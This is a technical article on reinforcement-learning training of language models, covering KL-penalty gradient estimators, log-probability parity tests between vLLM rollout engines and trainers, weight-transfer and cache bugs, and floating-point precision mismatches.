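
A trainer can compute the KL correctly at every step and still apply the wrong penalty. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this problem in open-source projects and in the pseudocode of well-known papers, including GRPO's. The KL divergence is an average over tokens that the current policy samples, so changing the weights changes both the quantity being averaged and how often each token occurs. For an unbiased estimate k of the KL on a sampled token y, the full gradient has two terms:

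$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]+\mathbb E\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed. If the trainer adds k to the loss, as GRPO does, it computes only the first term. If it subtracts k from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, k is a constant that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, so the trainer computes only the second term.

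For k1, the first term is zero. The gradient of k1 is the gradient of log π, and its average over the policy's own samples is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, while subtracting it from the reward gives the complete gradient.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − r)∇log π. The part without r averages zero, as before. In the other part, r converts an average over the current policy's tokens into one over the reference policy's:

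$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k_3]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. It is also zero when the models are equal and moves them closer together when they differ, but combined with a reward it leads to a different final policy. Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", while other papers call it "forward". k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but it has the correct gradient when used as a loss.

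All three estimates are zero at initialization, so the check passes for each. An engineer can also set the advantages to zero on the same batch and measure the gradient of the KL term alone. The k3 gradient is zero on every token because r is 1. The k1 gradient averages to zero only over many samples, so it will usually be visibly non-zero on a single batch. This test detects k1 in the loss, but not the reversed direction of k3.

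Tang and Munos tested the consequences on a model with 100 possible outputs, small enough to compute the exact gradient. With k1 as the loss, the KL increased as the weights drifted at random. With k3, the KL fell, but more slowly than with the exact gradient. In larger experiments, the result depended on how far the policy was from the reference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics with β = 0.001 reached about the same reward at a given KL with either k3 or the correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient lowered the KL, but k3 made little progress.

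Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 or k3 in either the loss or the reward. Several runs with k1 in the loss were unstable, and putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all four values of β. Training with k3 in the loss was stable, but k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, the relative advantage of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss on Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training domain. On Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science. Shah and colleagues could not explain the gap from the metrics they examined. In their code reasoning experiment, the run without any KL penalty did best, so even a correct penalty isn't necessarily useful.

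### The perturbation test

A stronger test moves the model away from the reference policy and compares the trainer's gradient with a known answer. The yes-or-no model from the previous section, whose only weight is the log-odds of "yes", is large enough. Suppose the reference policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the engineer raises the current policy's weight from 0 to log 4 = 1.386, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The exact KL divergence is

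$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.193$$

A finite difference estimates the gradient of the KL without any formula that could contain the same mistake as the trainer. The KL is 0.194964 when the weight is raised by 0.01 and 0.190528 when it is lowered by 0.01. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a gradient of about 0.222.

Sampling would add noise to the trainer's side of the comparison, but it isn't needed. A batch of four "yes" responses and one "no" has exactly the frequencies that the current policy assigns, so its average equals the expected value:

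```python
theta = torch.tensor(4.0, dtype=torch.float64).log().requires_grad_()
ref = torch.tensor([0.5, 0.5], dtype=torch.float64).log()
batch = torch.tensor([0, 0, 0, 0, 1])        # four "yes", one "no"

def logps(t):
    return torch.stack([t, torch.zeros_like(t)]).log_softmax(0)

def exact_kl(t):
    return (logps(t).exp() * (logps(t) - ref)).sum()

h = 0.01
expected = (exact_kl(theta + h) - exact_kl(theta - h)).detach() / (2 * h)
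loss = trainer_kl(logps(theta)[batch], ref[batch]).mean()
actual, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, theta)
```

Here `trainer_kl` stands for the trainer's own penalty function. For a penalty in the reward, the engineer multiplies each estimate, held constant, by the gradient of its log-probability and averages the products. This should happen before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, which would rescale the penalty. The results are:

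| Estimate | Average value | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

k1 and k3 have the same correct value and, between them, four different gradients. The negative sign for k3 in the reward means that this penalty pushes the policy away from the reference, which may be part of the reason for the collapses that Shah and colleagues saw. For k1 and k3, the last two columns add up to 0.222, as the two-term formula requires.

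The perturbation has to be large. If the current policy gave "yes" a probability of 0.51, the gradient of k3 as a loss would differ from the correct one by only 0.03 per cent, so a test with a normal tolerance would still pass. At a probability of 0.8, the gradient is 35 per cent too large.

Whether 0.300 counts as a failure depends on what the trainer is supposed to implement. Tang and Munos call differentiating k3 a bug. But DeepSeek's published GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so a faithful implementation of GRPO should give 0.300, and the test should then compare it with the finite difference of the KL in the opposite direction. Arguments for k3 often rest on how well it estimates the KL's value. *Overview of RL for LLMs*, for example, credits it with "much better gradient behavior" because it is unbiased, non-negative and less noisy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization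 in RLHF*, object that principles for estimating a value don't carry over to a term meant to supply a gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes k3+, which combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. In the yes-or-no model, k3+ would log 0.193, just like k3, but apply a gradient of 0.222, so an engineer could not tell k3+ from k3 in the logs.

Comparing the value as well as the gradient catches swapped arguments. If a programmer passes the two policies' log-probabilities to k3 in the wrong order, the result is still zero at initialization and never negative, but on the five-response batch it is 0.167 instead of 0.193.

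A one-token model can't test how a penalty handles sequences. Suppose the response has two tokens, and both policies choose "yes" or "no" with equal probability for the first. After "yes", the current policy gives "yes" and "no" the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference policy gives 0.5 and 0.5. After "no", both policies give 0.5 and 0.5. Making "yes" less likely as the first token would lower the KL of the whole response, and the exact gradient for the first token's weight is 0.25 × 0.193 = 0.048. A loss that adds up separate penalties for each token gives zero for this gradient, because the policies agree on the first token and the loss ignores that token's effect on the second penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives 0.048, provided that the first token's return includes the penalty on the second. A batch of 20 responses matches the current policy's probabilities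 exactly: eight "yes, yes", two "yes, no", and five each of "no, yes" and "no, no".

All of these figures assume that the current policy generated the batch. After the first update, the current policy no longer matches the old one, and Shah and colleagues note that all four of their configurations are then biased. For separate token penalties, multiplying k1 or k3 by the importance ratio and adding the product to the loss restores the correct gradient if the trainer also differentiates the ratio. An engineer can test this by keeping the batch of four "yes" and one "no", treating 0.8 as the old policy's probability, and changing the current policy's weight again before comparing the gradients.

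## Matching log-probabilities between rollout engine and trainer in a vLLM migration

A wrong temperature or an off-by-one error can pass both previous checks, because the log-probabilities they compare often come from the same trainer function. A *parity test* compares the trainer with a separate program, the rollout engine. The engineer loads the same weights into both, scores the same tokens with each, and compares the log-probabilities token by token. In 2026, ServiceNow had to make these log-probabilities match again after it moved its trainer, PipelineRL, to a rewritten version of vLLM and the reward curve changed.

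### Running the parity test

The engine generates a batch of responses with the real run's sampling settings and returns each token's log-probability. The trainer then computes log-probabilities for the same responses with dropout off. It should receive token IDs rather than text, because retokenizing text can split it differently. vLLM's *Debugging*, a guide to the trainer vime, describes options for saving responses to a file and loading them later without starting the engine, so an engineer can repeat the trainer's half of the test on identical input.

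NVIDIA's guide for NeMo RL sets out the conditions to vary: responses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, batches of 1, 8 and 32, different temperatures, and both random sampling and greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token). It also recommends repeating the tests, for instance ten times, to see how much the results vary. The guide measures the error on n tokens as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\big|\log p_i^{\text{trainer}}-\log p_i^{\text{engine}}\big|$$

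This is the average factor by which the two probabilities differ. A perfect match gives 1.0, and NVIDIA investigates anything above 1.05 when both programs use the same precision.

As with the importance ratio, an average can hide a large mismatch on a single token. If 999 tokens match exactly and the engine gives the last one a probability of 0.9 while the trainer gives it 0.02, the factor for that token is 45, but the average is only 1.044. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* shows that such tokens occur in practice. The average difference in probability per batch was small, but the largest reached 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. The test should therefore record the maximum as well as the average.

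*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, uses the Pearson correlation between the rollout and trainer probabilities. The correlation is convenient to plot but ignores any constant factor, so it is still exactly one if every trainer probability is 10 per cent too low.

The comparison should also break errors down by position, since a small error can add up over a long response. If every log-probability is off by 0.0001 in the same direction, the log-probability of a 10,000-token response is off by 1, so its probability is wrong by a factor of 2.7. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch for whole responses grew with their length. An error that begins abruptly partway through a response probably has a different cause, such as a weight update during generation.

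The following code computes these statistics:

```python
# same weights and token IDs; arrays are [responses, positions]
m = loss_mask.bool()
d = trainer_logp - engine_logp
pt, pe = trainer_logp[m].exp(), engine_logp[m].exp()

bias = d[m].mean()
factor = d[m].abs().exp().mean()               # NVIDIA's measure
worst = (pt - pe).abs().max()
corr = torch.corrcoef(torch.stack([pt, pe]))[0, 1]
by_position = torch.where(m, d.abs(), 0.0).sum(0) / m.sum(0).clamp(min=1)
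```

### Raw and processed log-probabilities

The rollout engine and the trainer can compute identical *logits*, the scores a model gives to every token in its vocabulary, and still return different log-probabilities. Before sampling, the engine may divide the logits by the temperature, apply penalties, or discard all but the most probable tokens. vLLM's V1 guide lists four settings for what the engine returns: `raw_logprobs`, `processed_logprobs`, `raw_logits` and `processed_logits`. The default, `raw_logprobs`, returns log-probabilities computed before any of this processing.

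Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the engine samples at a temperature of 0.7:

| Token | Raw probability | Probability at temperature 0.7 | Raw divided by processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.771 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.185 | 1.32 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.044 | 2.03 |

A trainer that correctly applies the temperature computes 0.771 for token A. Dividing that by the engine's raw value gives an importance ratio of 1.16 before any update. If the engine instead returns processed values and the trainer doesn't apply the temperature, the ratio is 0.86.

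When the engine returns raw log-probabilities, the trainer's are higher on average, here by 0.030 per token. The engine samples from the processed distribution, so the average gap is the KL divergence between the processed and raw distributions, which can't be negative.

Recomputation hides both errors from the ratio-of-one check because the trainer computes the same probability twice, 0.771 in the first case and 0.665 in the second. The first error is harmless as long as the loss doesn't use the engine's numbers. The second is harmful because the trainer calculates gradients for a distribution that the engine did not sample from. A parity test instead measures what *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* calls the *mismatch ratio*, the trainer's old probability divided by the engine's, which is 0.86 here.

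Processed values are only comparable if the trainer applies the same processing. If the engine samples at temperature 1 but keeps only the two most probable tokens, their processed probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269. A trainer without the filter still computes 0.665 and 0.245, so the ratio is 0.91 for both. The statistics respond very differently to these faults:

| Statistic | Correct value | Raw values at temperature 0.7 | Filter missing in trainer | One bad token in 1,000 |
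|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability difference | 0 | 0.030 | −0.094 | −0.004 |
| NVIDIA's measure | 1 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Largest probability difference | 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.995 |

The last column assumes that the other 999 probabilities match and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A high correlation is poor evidence that the two programs return the same quantity.

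Raw values can also let a faulty configuration pass. If the engine filters tokens but returns raw log-probabilities, these exactly match those of a trainer without the filter, even though the engine can never sample token C. NVIDIA warns more generally that a test on the engine's own samples can't reveal tokens the engine leaves out. It suggests a second test on text sampled from the trainer, though it finds testing only the engine's samples sufficient in practice. In this example, the second test would help only with processed values, because the raw log-probability of C looks normal. A test at temperature 1 without filters or penalties can't detect a mix-up between raw and processed values, because the two are identical under those settings.

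### ServiceNow's migration of PipelineRL

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) presents a training system meant to keep GPUs busy without training on responses from badly outdated weights. The trainer sends new weights to the rollout engine while the engine is still generating responses. *vLLM V0 to V1*, by Rafael Pardinas and Ehsan Kamalloo, describes PipelineRL's move from vLLM 0.8.5, which ran the original V0 engine, to 0.18.1, which ran V1, a substantial rewrite.

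PipelineRL uses bypass, so any change in vLLM's log-probabilities directly affects the loss. The engineers ran the same workload on vLLM V0 and V1, with GSPO as the objective. Early in training, the trainer's log-probabilities and the reward in the V1 run diverged from those in the V0 reference run. Clip rate, entropy and the KL between the new and old policies also differed, and the clip rate was the easiest signal to read.

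Pardinas and Kamalloo considered three possible causes: V1 might return log-probabilities with a different meaning, it might process the same requests differently, or the RL objective might need a correction for outdated or mismatched data. They write that they suspected the objective too early, and made progress once they treated the other two as engine problems to rule out first.

vLLM V1 returned raw log-probabilities, while PipelineRL expected processed ones. An early edition of vLLM's V1 guide documented this difference. Setting `logprobs-mode` to `processed_logprobs` removed the obvious offset, and the mean ratio stayed very close to one, but clip rate, KL, entropy and reward still diverged from the reference run.

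The identity from the section on the importance ratio probably explains why the mean recovered by itself. If the engine returns the probabilities it sampled from, and can sample every token to which the trainer gives nonzero probability, the expected ratio is one, however much the two sets of probabilities differ. Returning raw values broke the first condition, and returning processed values restored it. Any remaining fault that changed both the sampling and the returned probabilities did not move the mean, so an engineer who watched only the mean ratio would have thought the migration was finished.

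**Runtime defaults.** The initial V1 run left prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling unset, so vLLM's new defaults applied. An engine stores the keys and values it computes for each token in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Prefix caching* reuses them when another request begins with the same tokens, which is safe while the weights stay the same. In RL the weights keep changing, so the engine can reuse results computed with old weights. The engineers turned off both prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling. They also found that the initial run had included an improvised attention-setting override that was not in the saved configuration.

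V0 updated weights during generation by pausing at a step boundary, loading the new weights and continuing without clearing its caches. The engineers reproduced this in V1 by pausing with `mode="keep"`, which freezes unfinished requests, and `clear_cache=False`. Finishing all requests and clearing the caches at every update would have been stricter, but it would not have tested whether V1 could match V0. The lag, which is the number of steps by which the engine's weights trail the trainer's, helped with the diagnosis. Later in training, it was more persistent in the initial V1 run than in the corrected one.

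**A float32 output layer.** The trainer computed the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into logits, in float32. The rollout engine did not, and the curves matched only after it also used float32 for that layer. MiniMax-M1's developers had found a similar fault by comparing the two programs layer by layer. They traced the mismatch to large values in the output layer, and switching it to float32 raised the correlation between the trainer's and engine's probabilities. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also includes float32 logits in its training recipe. In its tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, they made little difference with the recipe's own loss but gave large gains with losses similar to GRPO's.

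With all four changes, the V1 run closely followed the V0 run on clip rate, KL, entropy and reward. A separate test used batch-invariant computation, which makes a request's result independent of the other requests in its batch. The mismatch remained, the lag and clip rate were higher, and the test complicated communication between GPUs. Pardinas and Kamalloo reject the initial V1 run as a fair baseline because it changed the engine and several defaults at once.

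No reported runs isolate the runtime defaults, the weight updates or the output layer, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Because V0 was the reference, matching it also preserved one of its imperfections. After a weight update, unfinished requests still continue with keys and values computed with the old weights.

A parity test on a single batch could have exposed the raw log-probabilities before training, and probably the output layer difference too if the tolerance was tight enough. The caching and update differences appear only when weights change while the engine is running, so they need a different test.

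Upgrade problems can have causes other than a change in what the log-probabilities mean. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, users of the trainer prime-rl reported worse reward curves after upgrading to that version of vLLM. Switching between log-probabilities from before and after filtering did not explain the drop. A reply suggested the sampler or numerical differences as possible causes but did not confirm either.

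### Repeating the test after a weight transfer

An engine usually loads its first weights from disk and receives later ones from the trainer through different code, so a parity test at startup can pass even if every later transfer fails. NVIDIA notes that weights in the wrong shape or order tend to produce very wrong text, while weights the trainer never updates in the engine can cause an error that grows during training. A single test after the first small update might miss that growing error.

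The test needs two runs, one with identical weights in the engine and trainer and one with different weights. Sending the engine the weights it already has should change nothing, so any change reveals corruption. A transfer that does nothing would also pass this first run, so the second starts with different checkpoints in the engine and trainer, as in vLLM's asynchronous RL example. After that transfer, the engine's log-probabilities should match the trainer's and no longer match its own earlier ones.

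erictang000 (2026), in *[models] Add nemotron-nano-30b-a3b to CI*, documents a fault of this kind in the SkyRL trainer. Before the transfer, the trainer's and engine's log-probabilities differed by 0.0426, within the limit of 0.05. Afterwards, the engine's mean log-probability fell from −0.14 to −1.60, meaning the typical token probability fell from 0.87 to 0.20.

The trainer had sent 6,243 valid tensors in the right order, with no infinite or undefined values, but vLLM corrupted some of the weights while reloading them. In the model's 23 Mamba layers (an alternative to attention), two names referred to the same block of memory. vLLM's reloading code treated them as separate, created an uninitialized array for one of them, and copied its contents over the correct weights. Comparing log-probabilities revealed the error, which checks on the weights leaving the trainer could not have caught.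 The fix made vLLM skip the second name when reloading.

With vLLM 0.19, the same test had produced undefined values, which are hard to overlook. The upgrade to 0.20 made the failure silent, because the values were now finite but wrong and 36 warnings about weights that failed to load had disappeared.

The repaired test compares two separately generated responses, one from before the transfer and one from after. Even with greedy decoding, small numerical differences made responses of about 10,000 tokens end at different lengths, so erictang000 shortened them to the same length and raised the limit on the difference from 0.2 to 0.5. The new limit still catches the old difference of 1.46 but could miss a milder fault. Having the trainer score the engine's exact tokens would avoid the problem and allow a tighter limit.

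jamesbraza (2026), in *Fix silent MoE corruption in the legacy multi-chunk weight sync*, describes another transfer fault in SkyRL. The trainer sent its weights in several chunks, and after each one vLLM restored every layer missing from that chunk to its earlier state. A test that sends everything in one chunk would pass. A maintainer objected that a 30-billion-parameter model with several chunks seemed to train normally. In reply, jamesbraza argued that it was still being corrupted, and that the damage grows with the number of chunks and transfers.

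The proposed fix includes a test that sends several chunks and requires vLLM to print no loading warnings. In the Mamba case, vLLM 0.20 printed no warnings even though the weights were wrong, so such a test should also compare log-probabilities.

### Testing for stale caches

An engine with correct weights can still produce wrong log-probabilities if it reuses results cached under old weights. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* explains that the engine finds cached blocks by labels that do not depend on the weights, so a block from before an update still matches. The trainer can clear the caches at each update or prevent matches between versions of the weights by giving requests a different `cache_salt` for each version. SGLang clears its KV cache by default when it loads new weights from disk.

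In May 2026, the vLLM contributor aoshen02, in *[Engine] Reset KV connector cache in pause_generation cascade*, reported that `clear_cache=True` emptied the engine's own prefix cache but not an external store connected to it, so a later request could receive results from the old policy. The contributor closed this proposal in favour of a combined fix.

A test for stale caches takes five steps:

1. Send a long prompt to the engine, so that it fills the prefix cache.
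2. Transfer clearly different weights.
3. Send the same prompt again, generate a response, and save its log-probabilities.
4. Score that response in the trainer with the new weights.
5. Repeat the test with prefix caching off.

If a mismatch disappears when caching is turned off, the likely cause is stale cached results. Otherwise, the likely cause is the weights or the numerical routines. The test has to repeat a prompt exactly, because a new prompt would have no cached results to reuse.

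Sending the finished response back to vLLM as a prompt and requesting its log-probabilities provides a third measurement to compare with those from the trainer and from generation. vLLM ignores the prefix cache for such requests and processes the full prompt again, so this measurement can't detect a stale cache on its own. At temperature 1 without filters, raw and processed log-probabilities are the same, so all three measurements can be compared directly. If the trainer then agrees with vLLM's log-probabilities for the finished text but not with those from generation, the weights are probably correct and the fault is probably in the cache or in the routines that generate one token at a time.

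PipelineRL's configuration complicates the test because the weights can change in the middle of a response. vLLM can label each stretch of tokens with the weight version that generated it, but the user supplies the labels, and vLLM doesn't check them against the weights. With `clear_cache=False`, tokens generated after an update won't match exactly even when each stretch is scored with the right checkpoint, because the model still uses keys and values computed with the old weights. Testing the transfer therefore requires clearing the caches or waiting until no request is in progress.

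### Repairing the engine before correcting the objective

The trainer's loss can also include a correction for mismatched log-probabilities. Truncated importance sampling, for example, multiplies a token's loss by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, with that ratio capped. Pardinas and Kamalloo argue that adding such a correction at the start of the migration would have mixed up whether the engine returned the right log-probabilities with whether the objective still needed a correction once it did. A correction can compensate for a broken engine and make the training curve harder to interpret.

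The temperature example gives a stronger reason. If the engine and trainer both use a temperature of 0.7, the sampling is correct and every token should have a weight of one. But if the engine returns raw log-probabilities, the correction assigns weights of 1.16, 0.75 and 0.49 to tokens A, B and C. This increases the influence of the token the model already prefers and reduces that of the others. The raw values were harmless under recomputation until the correction used them.

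A stale cache is different, because the engine returns the probabilities it sampled from. Without filters, the correction is then valid for each token, but it doesn't fix the cache, and unequal weights make the gradient noisier. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* adds that a per-token weight corrects only for the token's probability given the preceding text, not for how likely the engine was to generate that text.

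Pardinas and Kamalloo accept a correction when responses are deliberately stale, when the engine generates them asynchronously, or when the engine can't be made equivalent to the trainer. PipelineRL still generates responses asynchronously after the repairs. For the next stage, they recommend keeping the log-probabilities from generation, recomputing the old policy's log-probabilities in the trainer, and separating the mismatch correction from the ratio that measures the policy update. They also suggest tracking the effective sample size, which falls as the correction weights become more unequal.

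*Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a guide to Swift, another training library, describes a setting that logs such measures without changing the loss. One of them is the mean importance weight, which is ideally 1.0, but its expected value is also 1.0 in many faulty runs, as in the PipelineRL migration. In the earlier example, the engine gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trainer gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The mean weight is then 1.0, while the effective sample size is 0.96 instead of 1.

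## How exact the log-probability match has to be

A trainer and a rollout engine can compute slightly different log-probabilities even when neither has a bug, so a parity test needs a tolerance. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that small differences can make a run collapse, but researchers disagree about how closely the two programs have to match.

### Why correct programs disagree

Computers round the result of every floating-point operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice has no effect. Adding the two ones first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPU programs usually add up long sums in float32, which makes this effect much smaller but doesn't remove it.

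A model's matrix multiplications consist of such sums. A GPU routine, or *kernel*, splits each sum into blocks called tiles, adds up each block, and combines the totals. The batch size can change the tiling, so the result for one request can depend on how many other requests the engine processes with it. The trainer and the engine can also get different results when they use the same kernels. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the engine generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes many positions of a response at once. The same kernel then receives inputs of different shapes and may add numbers in a different order.

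The kernels usually differ too. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) notes that vLLM combines three matrix multiplications in each attention layer into one, while Hugging Face's Transformers library may run them separately. The programs can also round at different points. When a compiler *fuses* two operations into one kernel, the intermediate result can stay in float32, whereas separate kernels may store it in bfloat16. If the intermediate result is 1.003 and the next operation subtracts 1, the fused kernel returns about 0.003, but the separate kernels return 0 because the nearest bfloat16 number to 1.003 is 1. Both programs nominally run in bfloat16, so comparing their configuration files would not reveal the difference.

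These errors pass through dozens of layers and occasionally change a prediction. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example with Qwen3-8B, in which vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that". In the trainer, with the same weights, the most likely continuation was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 0.56.

### A rollout engine that matches the trainer exactly

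VeXact, the engine built for that study, removes these differences by using the same Hugging Face model code as the trainer and the same batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order. Batch invariance alone would not be enough, because an engine can give consistent results that still differ from the trainer's. This may be why a mismatch remained in ServiceNow's batch-invariant test of PipelineRL.

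The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch. One of the two models was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

| | Mixture-of-experts run | Dense run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Training data | DAPO-Math-17k | Sanity-Test-R1D-1.5B, selected maths problems |
| Batch size | 512 | 64 |
| Longest response | 20,480 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
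| Training reward with vLLM | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 | Unstable |
| Training reward with VeXact | Rose to 0.753 | Much more stable |

The mixture-of-experts run from the first section used problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for validation. Its reward on them fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact.

REINFORCE has no ratio for the mismatch to distort, so the mismatch must do harm in another way. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes one, called drift. The gradient of a policy's log-probability averages zero over its own samples, but not over another policy's. Suppose the engine gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, while the trainer gives them 0.6 and 0.4. As the trainer's log-odds of "yes" rise, its log-probability of "yes" changes at a rate of 0.4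 and that of "no" at −0.6. Over the engine's samples, the average is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1.

If both answers have an advantage of 1, a correct update would be zero on average, but this one makes "yes" less likely and moves the trainer towards the engine. If both have an advantage of −1, the update moves the trainer further from the engine. Advantages cancel across a group of responses but not at every point within them. After a mistake in a calculation, for example, most continuations are wrong and have negative advantages, so drift tends to widen the mismatch there.

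**Flat KL estimates in GRPO.** The study's GRPO runs used Qwen3-1.7B with the dense run's training data and four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation (the run described in the first section), the reward fell to 0.40 while the KL estimates stayed almost flat. The reward then partly recovered before dropping to almost zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse to zero. VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, a Llama 3.2 model and a second dataset.

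The KL estimates missed the first decline because they compared the trainer's current probabilities with its old ones and did not use the engine's. Under bypass, the old probabilities came from the engine, and both k1 and k3 rose noticeably.

A more informative metric was the average of −(r − 1)A, where r is the importance ratio and A is the advantage. It was computed separately for tokens with positive and negative advantages. Both averages stayed near zero when the denominator of r came from the engine's log-probabilities, but they separated when it came from the trainer's, with a larger shift for tokens with negative advantages. An engineer can log both versions of the metric and compare them, since they would be identical if the log-probabilities matched perfectly.

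An update should generally make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. The study checked this during the first 10 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by recalculating the log-probabilities of past responses after the updates. The log-probabilities of 17.3 per cent of the tokens had moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

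The difference is striking, but zero isn't an invariant of correct code. If s is the gradient of a token's log-probability, a small step of size η along the policy gradient changes the log-probability of token t by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_t)\approx\eta\,s_t\cdot\sum_j A_j s_j$$

The token's own term, ηA_t|s_t|², always has the right sign, but other tokens share the same weights and their terms can outweigh it. A small enough step guarantees only that the log-probability changes, each multiplied by its advantage, have a positive sum. Optimizers such as Adam weaken this guarantee because they rescale the gradient and mix in earlier gradients.

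vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports an exact match, between vLLM and TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library. The developers checked every kernel call in the forward pass, imported vLLM's fused operations into the trainer, and wrote the missing backward passes. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, the KL divergence between trainer and engine was exactly 0.0 at every step. The model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than in a 100-step run where the trainer and engine used different kernels.

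The exact run was 2.4 times slower, so fewer steps did not necessarily mean less time. It also ran synchronously on one machine, which is uncommon in large-scale training. The VeXact study reports no throughput figure to compare with this one.

### Precision experiments in TRL

Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, used a task so simple that any failure suggested a fault in the trainer. The reward was minus the number of tokens in the response, so the best policy was to stop immediately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with an asynchronous version of GRPO and changed only the number formats and the learning rate:

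| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's forward pass | vLLM | Learning rate | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| float32 | float32 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| float32 | float32 | float32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| float32 | float32 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| float16 | float16 | float16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

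The run in the second row failed even though its trainer was more precise than the one in the first. Dirhoussi and colleagues traced this to *phantom clipping*. Suppose a token has a positive advantage and rounding makes the trainer's log-probability for it 0.25 higher than vLLM's. The importance ratio is then e^0.25 = 1.28, above the clip limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient even though the policy hasn't changed. At step 3, the mismatched run clipped 13.5 per cent of tokens, compared with 1.0 per cent in the matched run.

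Experiments that changed the loss but kept the mismatched formats confirmed the cause. Training converged with every ratio forced to one, and also with the ratio calculated from an additional bfloat16 pass. It also converged with the error left in the ratio and ε raised from 0.2 to 10, which effectively turned clipping off. The error was therefore harmful mainly because it triggered clipping.

A mismatch can evidently do harm in ways other than phantom clipping. The REINFORCE collapses involved no clipping at all. Phantom clipping also can't explain why recomputation failed in the VeXact study, because the rounding error cancels when both probabilities in the ratio come from the trainer.

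In the fifth row of the table, the formats matched, so a parity test would have passed, but the run still failed. Bfloat16 rounds away an update of 10⁻⁶ to any weight larger than about 0.0003, so most of the optimizer's changes were lost. A parity test can't detect this fault in the weight update (class 5) because it compares log-probabilities under the same weights.

Dirhoussi and colleagues also ran a version of the update-direction test. After each update, they averaged the change in every token's log-probability, counting it as positive if it agreed with the sign of the advantage. In the matched run, this average was 8.2 per cent of the average absolute change, so only about 54 per cent of the total movement was in the right direction. In the mismatched run, the figures were 1.3 and 51 per cent. A healthy run can therefore be far from VeXact's perfect result, and a tester should compare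 a run's figure with that of a trusted run instead of requiring zero errors.

### Aligning only the rounding

Training may be stable without an exact match. Ke and colleagues ran vLLM and the Hugging Face trainer with and without compilation, which fuses kernels. Training was stable when both programs were compiled or neither was. It collapsed when only one was compiled, including in the default setup, where vLLM compiles its model and the trainer does not. Turning off compilation in vLLM restored stability without increasing the trainer's precision, which suggests that agreement between the two programs matters more than precision.

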